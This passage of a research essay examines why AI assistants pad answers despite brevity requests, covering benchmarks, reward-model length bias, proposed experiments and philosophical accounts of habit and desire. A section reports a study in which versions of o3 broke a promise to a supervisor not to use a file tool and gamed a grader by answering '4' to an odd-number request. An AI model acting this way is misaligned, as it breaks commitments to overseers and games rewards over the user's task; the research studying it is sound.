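| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.1% | 95.9% | 90.8% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.4% | 72.3% | 46.9% | 23.8% |

The commercial models needed the steps to stay accurate, but not the sentences around them. Only the small Qwen model lost much accuracy when its steps were terse. So when a model works through a problem in its answer, writing "16 − 3 − 4 = 9; 9 × 2 = 18" is justified even after a request for brevity, but introducing the problem or restating the result is not.

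On other tasks, even the steps were unnecessary. With 15-token replies, none of the four commercial models lost more than 2.6 points on yes-or-no questions about a passage, easy science questions or common-sense questions.

The collapse in the last column probably overstates how much accuracy models lose by answering without steps. Under the strictest instruction, the program cut off every reply at 20 tokens. A model that ignored the instruction and began to solve the problem would be cut off before reaching the answer, and Adeyemi and colleagues would count the reply as wrong. The 38.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 may therefore reflect both wrong guesses and unfinished solutions. The limit also hides how long the replies would have been, and so how often models wrote out their steps after being told not to. The effect was more extreme for Kimi K2.6, which Adeyemi and colleagues left out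 of their averages. Its reasoning used up the whole token allowance, and it returned no visible text on at least 99 percent of questions under all the restrictive instructions.

### Can extra words make answers worse?

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about written steps. Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from the five benchmarks Adeyemi and colleagues used, and found 115 problems on which small models did better than large ones. Three small and four large models then answered those 115 again under different instructions. The brief prompts limited answers to 50 words for mathematics and 10 for questions about a passage, and asked for a letter and one sentence on multiple-choice questions.

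| Instruction | Large models, accuracy | Small models, accuracy | Large models, median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.2% | 84.4% | 197 |
| Brief | 66.5% | 81.3% | 78 |
| Answer only | 61.7% | 69.5% | 57 |

Hakim concludes that writing at length leads large models to make mistakes, and that asking for brevity prevents this. If so, writing out the reasoning would often make the answer worse.

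But the way Hakim chose the problems inflates the gain. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right with one prompt and 80 right with a reworded prompt, but the second time it solves 12 of the 20 it had missed and fails on 12 it had solved. Anyone who looked only at the original 20 failures would see accuracy rise from 0 to 60 percent, although overall accuracy had not changed. Hakim's 115 problems were likewise the ones on which large models had done badly with the standard prompt. Because the models always chose the most likely next token, the standard prompt would reproduce the same failures, while any new prompt could turn some of them into correct answers.

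The same effect should have lowered the small models' scores, since Hakim had picked problems on which they did well. The small models lost only 3.1 points with the brief prompts, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Hakim also acknowledges that the four large models had a bigger deficit than large models in general, and therefore calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound.

Even at face value, a gain of 26.3 points on 115 problems adds only about 2 points across all 1,485. Hakim didn't try the brief prompts on the other 1,370, where a loss of 2.2 points would cancel the gain.

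The format of the answers may account for part of the rest. On multiple-choice questions, which made up 68 of the 115, the brief prompt asked for a letter but the standard prompt did not, and the scoring program marked a reply wrong if it couldn't find a letter. On easy science questions, the gap between small and large models fell from 71.4 to 18.8 points. On questions about a passage, where the standard prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", the gap barely changed, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim's explanation is instead that answering from a passage requires more elaboration. Hakim also checked 200 replies by hand and found that the program had read 98.5 percent correctly, but a random sample of that size would include only about 15 from the selected problems.

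*CAVEWOMAN* shows that this kind of error can be large. On science and mathematics exam questions, Gemma 4's accuracy appeared to rise from 36.5 to 71.9 percent when it dropped function words. But the program could also extract an answer from 88 percent of its replies, up from 49 percent, so Adeyemi and colleagues don't count such gains as better reasoning. On the whole of GSM8K, where Hakim's selection plays no part, dropping function words changed the commercial models' accuracy only slightly, by between −0.6 and +4.1 points.

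Hakim's comparison between brief and answer-only prompts is more reliable, because Hakim used neither prompt to choose the problems. Accuracy fell by 4.8 points for the large models and 11.8 for the small ones when the prompt allowed only the answer. This fits the view that models, especially small ones, need some words to work out an answer, although a sentence written after the answer letter can't have helped the model choose that letter.

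### Corrections and warnings

A short answer can also mislead if the question contains a mistake. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux et al., 2025), a safety benchmark from the company Giskard, used 876 test prompts based on satirical stories. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party wins an election. The story is invented, so a reply that only names Italy implies that it is true.

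About half of the prompts included an instruction to be brief, such as to answer "in a few words", and the others had a neutral instruction or none. Of 17 models that didn't reason before replying, 11 were significantly worse at resisting the false stories when told to be brief. The largest drop was 20 percent. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the 11, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant effect. The 11 models followed the request and their answers got worse, which is good evidence that a correction can be worth a longer answer.

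*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) suggests that models asked for short answers fail to correct false premises because effective rebuttals need more space. That can't be the whole explanation, because "None; that story is satire" takes five words, and the test also accepted a reply that the model knew of no such plan. A request for a few words may instead make the question look like a quiz question, where the premise is not in doubt, or the models may need to generate some text before they can detect the false premise.

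Later results count somewhat against that last possibility. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) compared models that reason before replying, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with models that don't. The reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims that a user stated outright, but no better with leading questions and subtle false premises. If models accepted false premises mainly for lack of room to think, reasoning first should have helped with these too. But the two groups also differed in their training, and the comparison didn't isolate the effect of asking for brevity.

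Warnings are harder to judge than corrections, because the answer may be accurate without them. Let p be the chance that the user doesn't know about a danger and would act differently if told, H the harm this would prevent, and c the cost of reading a sentence that the user asked not to get. The warning is worth including when

p × H > c.

Suppose a user asks for a daily diet of under 1,000 calories and adds "just list the meals". Le Jeune and colleagues note that such diets can cause severe nutrient deficiencies and that people should follow them only under medical supervision. The user may well not know this and may be about to start, so a one-sentence warning is justified, but a page on nutrition is not. Now suppose a user asks for 1,000 food calories in kilojoules, "number only", and the assistant replies "4,184" with the same warning. Nothing suggests that this user plans to eat so little,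 so the warning is very unlikely to help and is padding.

### Does the extra text appear where it should?

If extra words serve these purposes, models should write more of them when they are unsure, when a problem is hard, or when a mistake would be costly. The visible answer should also get shorter when a model can reason before replying.

Uncertainty is the best-supported explanation for the extra words, though the evidence comes from old models. GPT-4o was wordy least often on MMLU, where its overall recall was highest, and most often on NarrativeQA, where its recall was lowest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed this pattern less closely. It was wordy on 26 percent of questions in MMLU, its easiest set, but on only 13 percent in Qasper.

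The evidence on whether harder problems justify longer replies is mixed. Written steps mattered most in arithmetic, as expected. But when Hakim asked large models for only the answer, the median reply was 57 tokens, although a letter or a yes or no would have been enough for 102 of the 115 problems. Some of that text may have been reasoning, since the same models had failed those problems before. Reasoning can't explain the extra text that Borisov and colleagues found on trivial questions in YapBench, which needed little of it, though their prompts hadn't asked for brevity.

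Le Jeune and colleagues tested how models respond to users who speak enthusiastically about risky behavior, such as extreme dieting. The models responded safely in 70 to nearly 100 percent of cases, for instance by warning the user or suggesting an alternative. But every case involved a real risk, so a model that attached a warning to everything would have scored perfectly. A fair test would also include harmless requests on the same subjects, such as converting calories to kilojoules, and count the warnings in those responses.

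When a model reasons before answering, it can leave its working out of the visible answer. On questions about a passage, the model that Adeyemi and colleagues call GPT-5.4 showed the user about 56 tokens, while the bill implied about 198, most of them hidden reasoning. But in YapBench, switching on reasoning halved the excess length for one model and tripled it for another. Trivial questions need little working, so moving it out of the answer should have little effect there, and it can't explain why an answer would get longer.

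A simpler check is whether the extra text comes before or after the answer. Steps written before an answer may have helped the model find it, but text written afterward could not have. The text Claude Sonnet 4.5 added after its Git command therefore didn't help it find the command, and a command that only displays a project's status hardly needs a warning. An explanation after the answer can still help a reader check it or learn from it, but a user who asks for "the command only" has declined that help.

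## The argument that residual verbosity is a learned reward proxy

When a user asks for "the command only" and the assistant adds an explanation anyway, one remaining possibility is that training rewarded long answers and the assistant keeps writing them even when asked not to. The argument for this has five premises.

1. During training, the reward favored longer answers by more than their quality justified.
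2. The assistant learned to write longer answers for that reason.
3. The reward gave little credit for obeying requests to be brief.
4. The tendency to write at length carries over to prompts that contain such a request.
5. Vague requests, inability and useful purposes don't account for all the words that remain.

Premises 1 to 4 describe how length bias could add words to an answer that the user wanted short. Even if they are true, most of the extra words could have another cause, so the argument also needs premise 5. The conclusion depends on all five premises, and if each independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 33 percent.

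### Did the reward make assistants wordy?

The evidence for premise 1 is strong for older reward models. Human raters slightly favor longer answers, and the reward models that Cai and colleagues trained on such choices had a much stronger length bias.

The main objection is that developers have since corrected the problem. The four newer reward models in *One Bias After Another* apparently penalized length in solutions to mathematics problems. But Skywork reward models have favored longer answers to opinion questions, and a reward that favors length on only some kinds of prompts could still make an assistant wordy on those prompts. The evidence for premise 1 is therefore mixed for recent assistants.

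Premise 2 has the best evidence of the five because researchers can test it by changing only the reward. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, a response-conditioned reward model more than halved the length of an assistant's answers. ODIN, which separates length from quality, shortened them nearly as much, from 597 words to 336.

Answers still grow longer in current training runs. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), Nvidia's report on a small model, says that both reasoning and final answers grew considerably longer during reinforcement learning. The developers controlled this partly by strengthening the length penalty in the part of training that used a reward model. In the other parts, they stopped excluding answers that exceeded the maximum length, so that training could discourage them. The need for this second remedy suggests that the reward model wasn't the only cause.

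The main rival explanation is that residual verbosity comes from the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, whose training data is public. Some of its fine-tuning examples ask the model to extract information from a text. These prompts have a distinctive layout, with headings such as "Context:", and call for replies such as "YES" or "No". The researchers applied this layout to 1,500 reasoning questions without asking for short answers. Tülu 3 used 70 percent fewer tokens on average, often replying with a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14 percent. Qwen2-7B's answers stayed about the same length, so Tülu 3's training data probably caused the change.

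Answer length can depend on superficial features of a prompt that accompanied short or long answers in the training examples. Murray and colleagues found that such habits can survive later stages of training. A request for brevity might fail because it doesn't resemble the prompts that had short answers. When models reply at length to messages such as "42", Borisov and colleagues attribute this to a habit learned after pretraining, but the habit could have come from either the examples or the reward.

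Cai and colleagues' assistants started from the same model and differed only in the reward, so the examples can't explain the differences between them. Premise 2 is therefore well established for small open models. It is plausible for commercial assistants, but outsiders can't see how wordy they already were before preference training.

### When the reward ignores the request

A reward could favor length by default and still teach an assistant to be brief when asked. Premise 3 is that the reward didn't teach this, or didn't teach it well enough.

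In an invented example, two equally good answers are 80 and 240 words long. The reward rises by 0.005 per word, so the long answer scores 0.8 higher. With β = 0.4, the formula for the trained policy multiplies the odds of the long answer by e^(0.8/0.4) = e², or about 7.4. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model gives the long answer 88 percent of the time.

Now suppose the user adds "be brief". In the starting model, this makes the short answer four times as likely as the long one, so the long one appears 20 percent of the time. If the reward does not depend on the request, training still multiplies the odds of the long answer by 7.4, and it appears 65 percent of the time.

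A reward that does take account of the request changes this. Let Δ be the amount by which the request shifts the reward toward the short answer, so that the long answer's lead falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − Δ. Then

odds of the long answer after "be brief" = ¼ × e^((0.8 − Δ)/0.4).

| Δ | Long answer's lead in reward | Chance of the long answer after "be brief" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 65% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 40% |
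| 0.8 | 0 | 20% |
| 1.6 | −0.8 | 3% |

With Δ = 0.4, the reward gives credit for brevity, yet training still doubles the chance that a user who asked for a short answer gets the long one. Δ has to reach 0.8, the full length bonus, to leave the assistant as likely to follow the request as it was before training. Premise 3 is therefore stronger than necessary, because the argument only requires the credit for following the request to be smaller than the length bonus.

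The result also depends on how reliably the starting model follows brevity requests. If the request had made the short answer 100 times as likely as the long one, a reward that did not account for the request would have raised the chance of the long answer only from 1 to 7 percent. Thorough fine-tuning on brevity requests could therefore protect an assistant from a biased reward.

The direct evidence for premise 3 comes from small open reward models. Cai and colleagues' models did no better than chance at picking the answer that kept to a stated length limit. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* adds that public preference datasets seem to contain few prompts with such limits, so a reward model trained on that data would have little chance to learn about them.

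There is also evidence against the premise. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a public set of human comparisons and includes a five-point scale from succinct to verbose. Raters had instructions to judge length by the expectations the prompt set. Commercial developers can check numerical limits with a program. GPT-5.5 kept all its photo critiques under 150 words, which would be surprising if its training had not rewarded obeying limits.

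But the HelpSteer3 scale only describes how long an answer is for its prompt, and doesn't tell raters to prefer the shorter one. A program that counts words also can't check "be brief", because the request names no number. The premise is therefore more plausible for general requests than for numerical ones, but general requests are also where vagueness is the best rival explanation. Support for premise 3 is moderate for small open models, and there is little evidence either way for commercial ones.

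### A raised default or resistance?

Training can lengthen an assistant's answers without making it worse at responding to brevity requests. Suppose an assistant averages 150 words by default before preference training and 50 when asked to be brief, and training doubles its default to 300. If it now writes 100 words when asked, it still cuts its answers by two-thirds, so the request works as well as before. If it writes 250 words when asked, the learned tendency toward length is reducing the request's effect, and only this case counts as resistance.

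An assistant may write more than before because its default length has risen or because it follows requests for brevity less well. A more specific request should fix the first problem. An assistant that takes "be brief" to mean a third of its usual length can still obey "under 50 words", but one that follows brevity requests poorly will tend to exceed that limit too.

The two-answer example is a case of resistance. Before training, the average length is 160 words by default and 112 after "be brief", a cut of 30 percent. After training with the reward that doesn't account for the request, the averages are 221 and 184, a cut of 17 percent. The request still divides the trained assistant's odds of giving the long answer by four, but the learned tendency toward length outweighs this effect.

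*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* comes closest to testing this argument. It measured the same models with and without word limits in the prompt, and the table shows how often their answers exceeded those limits in each case.

| Model | Words, no limit | Words, with limit | Over the limit when not told it | Over the limit when told it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, ordinary DPO | 211 | 216 | 60.7% | 65.8% |
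| Same, with a length penalty | 187 | 178 | 48.6% | 45.0% |
| Same, with limits in the training prompts | 220 | 151 | 65.7% | 7.1% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 296 | 162 | 84.8% | 28.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, after more DPO | 218 | 135 | 66.8% | 15.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 303 | 145 | 88.6% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, after more DPO | 308 | 143 | 86.5% | 7.1% |

Stating a limit didn't shorten the answers of the model in the top row at all, more likely because the model had never learned to follow limits than because it was resistant to them. Even before any preference training, the pretrained Llama 2 70B exceeded the limits 62.6 percent of the time. The length penalty that Park and colleagues proposed for DPO made answers somewhat shorter, but the model still barely responded to the limit. Including limits in the training prompts nearly eliminated the violations without shortening answers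 to prompts without a limit.

Cai and colleagues found the same pattern. The Qwen assistant they trained from a pretrained model averaged 517 words without a length limit and 544 words with limits that averaged 180. It obeyed only 8 percent of the limits with the same length penalty, compared with 82 percent with response-conditioned training. An assistant can therefore ignore brevity requests because its training never taught it to follow them, whether or not the reward also favored length.

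The last four rows challenge premise 4 more directly. Llama 2 Chat and Llama 3 Instruct could already follow length limits fairly well. The researchers then trained them further on comparisons that never mentioned limits and that tended to favor length. Among pairs that differed by at least 10 words, the longer answer won 1,894 of 2,977. If a length tendency carried over to prompts with limits, this training should have increased violations. Instead, Llama 2 Chat's violations fell by nearly half, and Llama 3 Instruct's hardly changed.

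A defender of the argument can reply that the training gave neither model a new tendency toward wordiness that could carry over, since Llama 2 Chat's default length fell by about a quarter and Llama 3's rose by only five words. The researchers also chose which version of each model to report partly by its win rate under length limits, so they may have left out versions that had become worse at following those limits.

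*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) also found that DPO left the length of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers unchanged, and suggested that the model's extensive earlier training had made it stable. In the same study, DPO made answers 40 to 45 percent longer in a Tülu 2 model that had been through only supervised fine-tuning. A model like that would be better for testing premise 4.

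The Llama 2 Chat rows also show that a smaller proportional cut doesn't always mean more resistance. After the extra training, the model obeyed more limits, but its cut fell from 45 to 38 percent because its default responses had become shorter and left less to remove. The change in violations is a better measure for numerical limits, while the proportional cut is more useful for requests such as "be brief".

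Premise 4 has the weakest support of the five. The formula shows how a learned tendency could compete with a request, but no experiment described here isolates that effect in a model that could already follow requests.

### What the other explanations leave over

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking Inertia* that models write extra text even when an instruction clearly forbids it. They gave six models increasingly strict instructions to answer without explanation, and counted a reply as fully compliant only if it contained nothing of substance besides the answer. On open-ended questions, the strictest requests for the answer alone raised full compliance from almost zero to about 40 percent, averaged over the five models whose separate reasoning mode could be switched off. The other replies contained extra text or, in some cases, a badly formatted answer.

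Vague instructions are a poor explanation for the extra text, and so is trouble counting words, since a model doesn't need to count to leave out an explanation. But accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points under the strict instructions, so some of the text had been improving the answers. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which makes the extra text harder to justify there. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, discussed the content of a multiple-choice exam question before answering, although the prompt asked for only the final option.

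Residual verbosity could also come from a reward that doesn't favor length. Developers reward models for correct answers, and writing out the steps often helps models reach them. A model could learn to write steps for that reason, then keep writing them on questions that don't need them.

Premise 5 therefore omits three rival explanations that the argument must also rule out: wordiness could be a habit from fine-tuning examples, a habit from rewards for correctness, or a sign that the model never learned to follow the request. LARFT illustrates the last problem. Its small models improved after training on word targets, but we can't tell from this whether they had lacked practice or had a competing tendency.

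The best example for the argument is text that an assistant adds after fully answering a clear request, such as a summary when the user asked for "one line only". But assistants could have learned this habit from fine-tuning examples rather than from the reward model, and it is unclear how often current assistants do this when explicitly asked to be brief. Premise 5 is probably true of some answers, though there is no good estimate of how many.

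### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different results, so researchers could test them by comparing versions of one open model saved after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training. Each version would answer the same questions with no length request, with "be brief" and with "under 50 words".

| Explanation | Default length | Length after "be brief" | Violations of "under 50 words" |
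|---|---|---|---|
| Raised default | Grows in preference training | Grows in proportion | Little change |
| Resistance | Grows in preference training | Grows by a larger factor | Increase |
| Fine-tuning examples | Already long before it | Already long before it | Already common before it |
| Request never learned | Could be long or short | Close to the default throughout | Common throughout |

The supervised fine-tuned checkpoint would be the most important baseline, because pretrained models don't reliably answer questions. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, a pretrained Llama 3 8B averaged 1,935 words when the prompt set a limit, which is better evidence that the model rambles than that it resists length limits.

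Suitable models are available. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared the output diversity of 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They include a version from each stage of training and one trained directly from the pretrained model with rewards for following instructions. A brief search found no published comparison of how Olmo, Tülu or any other open model responds to brevity requests at each stage, though one may exist.

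*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that controlling length during DPO made the model's answers much shorter. This lowered benchmark scores at that stage but led to a better model after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 could therefore show what happens when developers restrain length, but it wouldn't be enough by itself. Tülu 2 would be a useful contrast, since *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) reports that the DPO versions of Tülu 2 generally write longer answers than those without DPO.

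Comparing training stages would show when a change happened but not necessarily why, because the stages differ in data as well as method. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives this warning about its own comparison of four versions of OLMo 2. The pretrained version failed a recall test 194 times in 400, the fine-tuned version 58 times, and the two later versions 49 and 48 times. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, but the comparison can't show which feature of that stage caused it.

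Researchers could get better evidence of the cause by training copies of one model that differ only in the reward, then giving them all the same brevity requests. Cai and colleagues have already done much of this experiment by training an assistant with an ordinary reward model, with ODIN, and with a response-conditioned reward model. ODIN mainly reduced the length bias, while the response-conditioned model also recognized length limits.

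If length bias causes residual verbosity, the assistant trained with ODIN should exceed length limits less often than the one trained with the ordinary reward. If verbosity also persists because assistants get no credit for obeying those limits, the one trained with the response-conditioned reward should exceed them even less often. A fourth reward would complete the design by favoring long answers by default and short ones on request. An assistant trained on it should follow the same pattern.

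The assistants that Lamparth and colleagues trained with and without a length penalty would also be nearly suitable. Each setting has repeated runs, so researchers could check whether any difference between settings exceeded the variation between runs. Because the penalty also reduced accuracy, researchers testing brevity would have to check that the shorter answers were still good.

In a third test, researchers could take answers to brevity requests, delete the unneeded sentences, and score both versions with the reward model used in training. If the assistant learned to add those sentences for the reward, the longer version should usually score higher, even with the brevity request in the prompt. The assistant should also add the most unneeded text on the kinds of question where the reward model's scores rise most with length.

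The kind of extra text an assistant writes also helps show whether the reward caused it. All five reward models tested in *One Bias After Another* scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated outright than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". If an assistant trained on one of them was asked to be brief and its extra words were mostly hedges, the reward would be an unlikely cause. Extra facts and elaboration would fit the reward explanation better. Researchers would still need to compare the answers with those the fine-tuned model gave before preference training, since the fine-tuning examples could have taught it to add the same kinds of sentence.

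## Habit, desire or weakness of will

Suppose the five-premise argument is right about some answers, and an assistant asked for one line writes six because training rewarded length. We might naturally say that the assistant wants to write at length, or that it can't help itself. These descriptions differ in when they predict the padding would stop. Psychologists and philosophers have defined habit, desire and weakness of will precisely enough to compare them, but they weren't writing about answer length, so applying their definitions here is an extrapolation.

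### Habit and the devaluation test

In the standard test for habit, a rat learns to press a lever for food. Experimenters then make the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness, and return the rat to the lever. Pressing delivers no food during the test, so the rat can't learn anything new about the result. If it presses less than before, its pressing was goal-directed, meaning it depended on the value of the expected food. If it presses as much as before, the pressing is a habit.

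According to *Predictive representations* (2024), behavior tends to be goal-directed after moderate training and habitual after extensive training. Dickinson (1985) argued that overtrained animals form habits because they no longer experience how changes in their performance affect what they get, not because of the amount of training itself. Brief training also favors habit when pressing is only loosely linked to food. Even rats that mostly behaved as if they had a goal did some pressing after the food was devalued, and the experimenters suspected that this remaining pressing was habitual.

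Preference training can create a similar condition. For example, if every answer that GRPO samples for a prompt is long, the scores can't show whether a short one would have done better. A habit of giving long answers could therefore persist even if short answers would now get a higher reward.

A request for brevity changes what the user wants but not what training rewarded. It is therefore not a devaluation, even though the assistant keeps producing length the user no longer wants, much as the rat keeps pressing. If an assistant were aiming for a high score, and its reward model had given no credit for brevity, a long answer would still be the best way to get that score. The assistant's padding would look like a habit even though it served a goal.

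An assistant can also comply with a brevity request out of habit. If "be brief" regularly came before short answers in the training examples, the phrase alone could trigger a short answer.

### Changing what a model expects to be rewarded

A closer counterpart to devaluation would be to change what the assistant believes about the reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to measure reward-seeking. They define it as how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a reward model or a program.

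Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one kind of behavior and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the documents had described only the grader's preference, the results would have been ambiguous, because a model might assume that users shared that preference and follow it for their sake.

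Højmark and colleagues tested intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 that had not had safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool it needed to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Further reinforcement learning apparently made the model's behavior depend more on the expected reward, which is the opposite of what overtraining tends to do in rats.

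Højmark and colleagues tested honesty and coding style, but the same design could work for length. Researchers would train one copy of a model on documents saying that graders reward long answers while users prefer short ones, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. They would then ask both copies questions and request brief answers. If the first copy padded more, its padding would be at least partly goal-directed. If both padded equally, habit would be the better explanation, provided that the copies used what they had learned. Researchers would have to check this, because Højmark and colleagues found that models rarely recalled such documents in some settings.

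This experiment would change which behavior earns the reward, much like moving the food to a different lever. It is closer to breaking the link between an action and its result, which psychologists also do to test habits, than to devaluing the food. It is unclear what would make a high score worthless to an assistant, or whether the score was ever worth anything to it.

### Two accounts of desire

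The most widely held theories of desire define it by its connection to action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a simple version, in which desiring something means being disposed to act so as to bring it about. By this definition, any assistant that reliably writes long answers would desire length. But a person who stutters would also desire to stutter, so many philosophers add belief to the definition. In their version, desiring something means being disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about.

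An assistant that wanted length in this sense should find other ways to be long when a user rules one out. It might expand the explanation when told to leave out the closing summary, or fill the code with comments when told to give only code. An assistant that had only learned to end with a summary would drop it without adding length elsewhere. Gemma 4's photo critiques got shorter on request but still mentioned most aspects of a photo more often than people's critiques did. So if the model was disposed toward anything there, it was toward covering every topic rather than writing at length.

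Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) rejects definitions of desire based on action. His main reason, according to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, is that intentions and habits also lead people to act. On Schroeder's account, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, an unconscious process that dopamine carries out in the brain. Desires usually lead to action and pleasure, but neither is part of what a desire is.

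On Schroeder's account, a system shaped by reward desires length only if it represents length and that representation drives reward-based learning. During preference training, a reward model can represent length and use it in the scores that drive the assistant's learning. The assistant may also represent length, but its representation doesn't set the reward. So if anything desires length in this sense, it is the reward model and the assistant together. Developers normally stop the training and leave out the reward model when they release the assistant. The released assistant then has no reward-based learning for a representation of length to drive, so it doesn't desire length on this account, even if its answers are long.

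In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) proposes a different version, in which desiring something is having a reward system that predicts it will be rewarding. Some reinforcement learning algorithms train a network to predict the score of an unfinished answer, and that network might qualify. But GRPO doesn't use such a network, and an assistant doesn't need one to answer users.

The reviewer also objects that Schroeder blurs two senses of "reward". In psychology, a reward is whatever makes the preceding behavior more likely, which requires no awareness or foresight. In ordinary speech, a reward is something a person deserves or consciously works for. A training score is a reward in the first sense, so calling it a reward is no evidence that the assistant wants it.

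### Does reward become the goal?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people make this mistake about reinforcement learning in general. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and these need not involve thinking about reward. In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a button to reward an AI system each time it puts trash in a can. This strengthens its tendencies to recognize trash, pick it up and put it away. The system may later learn what the button does, but that gives it no reason to press the button itself, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses.

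Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Training that selects for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies the reward, so it doesn't particularly favor reward optimizers. An assistant could therefore learn to add a paragraph after each answer without representing the score that such paragraphs received in training.

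Turner says in the essay that the analysis did not yet cover pretrained language models. Critics have pointed out that these models already know about rewards and graders, so training could strengthen that kind of reasoning from the start. Turner has since accepted this, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce models that mainly pursue the reward signal. Other critics argue that even a simple training algorithm can produce a model that plans how to get reward.

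Some of the o3 versions behaved more as the critics would expect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, gives an example in which the user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered "4", which would earn the reward without completing the task. This single example doesn't show that the model reliably chose this way.

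Turner's argument is a persuasive reason not to assume that a rewarded assistant wants reward, but it can't rule out that some do. What drives a model may also differ between tasks. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model could rely in ordinary chat on rough rules about what satisfies users, yet reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training. The rough rules alone may be enough to explain padding in chat.

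### An assistant that agrees and apologizes

Now imagine an assistant that agrees an answer should be one line, writes six, and apologizes. In a person, this might look like weakness of will. Philosophers often analyze weakness of will as acting against one's own better judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives Donald Davidson's definition from 1970, on which a person shows it in doing b if and only if

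- (a) the person does b intentionally;
- (b) the person believes that an alternative, a, is open to them; and
- (c) the person judges that, all things considered, a would be better than b.

Here b is writing six lines and a is writing one. For Davidson, an intentional act is one done for a reason, so condition (a) fails if the extra lines are only a habit. The condition is more plausibly met if the assistant wrote them because it expected them to score well. Condition (b) requires the assistant to believe that it can write the shorter answer. The steering experiments showed that a model could sometimes write a shorter answer than it did, but not that it believed it could.

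Condition (c) is the hardest to assess. Davidson distinguished judging that all the reasons favor an action from concluding outright that the action is better, much as a detective can think the evidence points to a suspect without yet concluding that the suspect is guilty. He thought a weak-willed person makes only the first judgment. Michael Bratman's example of Sam, who is drinking the night before an early start, suggests that this account is too narrow. Sam says, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." The imagined assistant sounds like Sam, since it says outright that one line would be better.

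But the assistant may say this without judging it to be true. The philosopher R. M. Hare noted that people sometimes say they ought to do something when they mean only that others would say they ought to. An assistant could learn to agree with a user's reasonable request because agreement scored well, or because polite replies in its training examples began that way. The apology is even weaker evidence of such a judgment, since training could teach an assistant to apologize for any visible mistake.

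Even if training produced the agreement, that doesn't by itself show that the agreement is empty, because people learn their judgments too. Testing whether it fits the assistant's other behavior would be more informative. Researchers could show the assistant the one-line and six-line answers without saying who wrote them, ask which better follows the request, and ask it to edit the longer one. If it consistently chose the one-line answer and cut the five extra lines from the longer one, its agreement would be more than a stock phrase.

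Even consistent choices may have little influence on how a model writes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as policies or numbers of lives saved. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to them predicted new ones with 94 percent accuracy. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. AI judges preferred the work written for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2 percent of the time, which is consistent with chance.

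By contrast, when the prompt directly urged the models to do well, judges preferred their work 76.8 percent of the time. The urging also made their reports on technical incidents about 66 words longer on average. So what a model says it prefers can affect its writing much less than a direct instruction does. This looks a little like weakness of will, but the models may not have believed in the sponsor. The outcomes were also unrelated to the writing, whereas a judgment that a one-line answer is better is about the answer itself.

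Richard Holton proposed a different definition in 1999, based on resolutions instead of judgments. A resolution is an intention formed to resist inclinations that a person expects to have later. According to a review of his later book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, weakness of will is unreasonably revising a resolution in response to those inclinations. Someone who resolves to go running tomorrow is weak-willed if they drop the plan out of laziness, but not if they drop it because they broke a leg. Holton originally claimed that this was what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will, but withdrew that claim in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, written with Joshua May.

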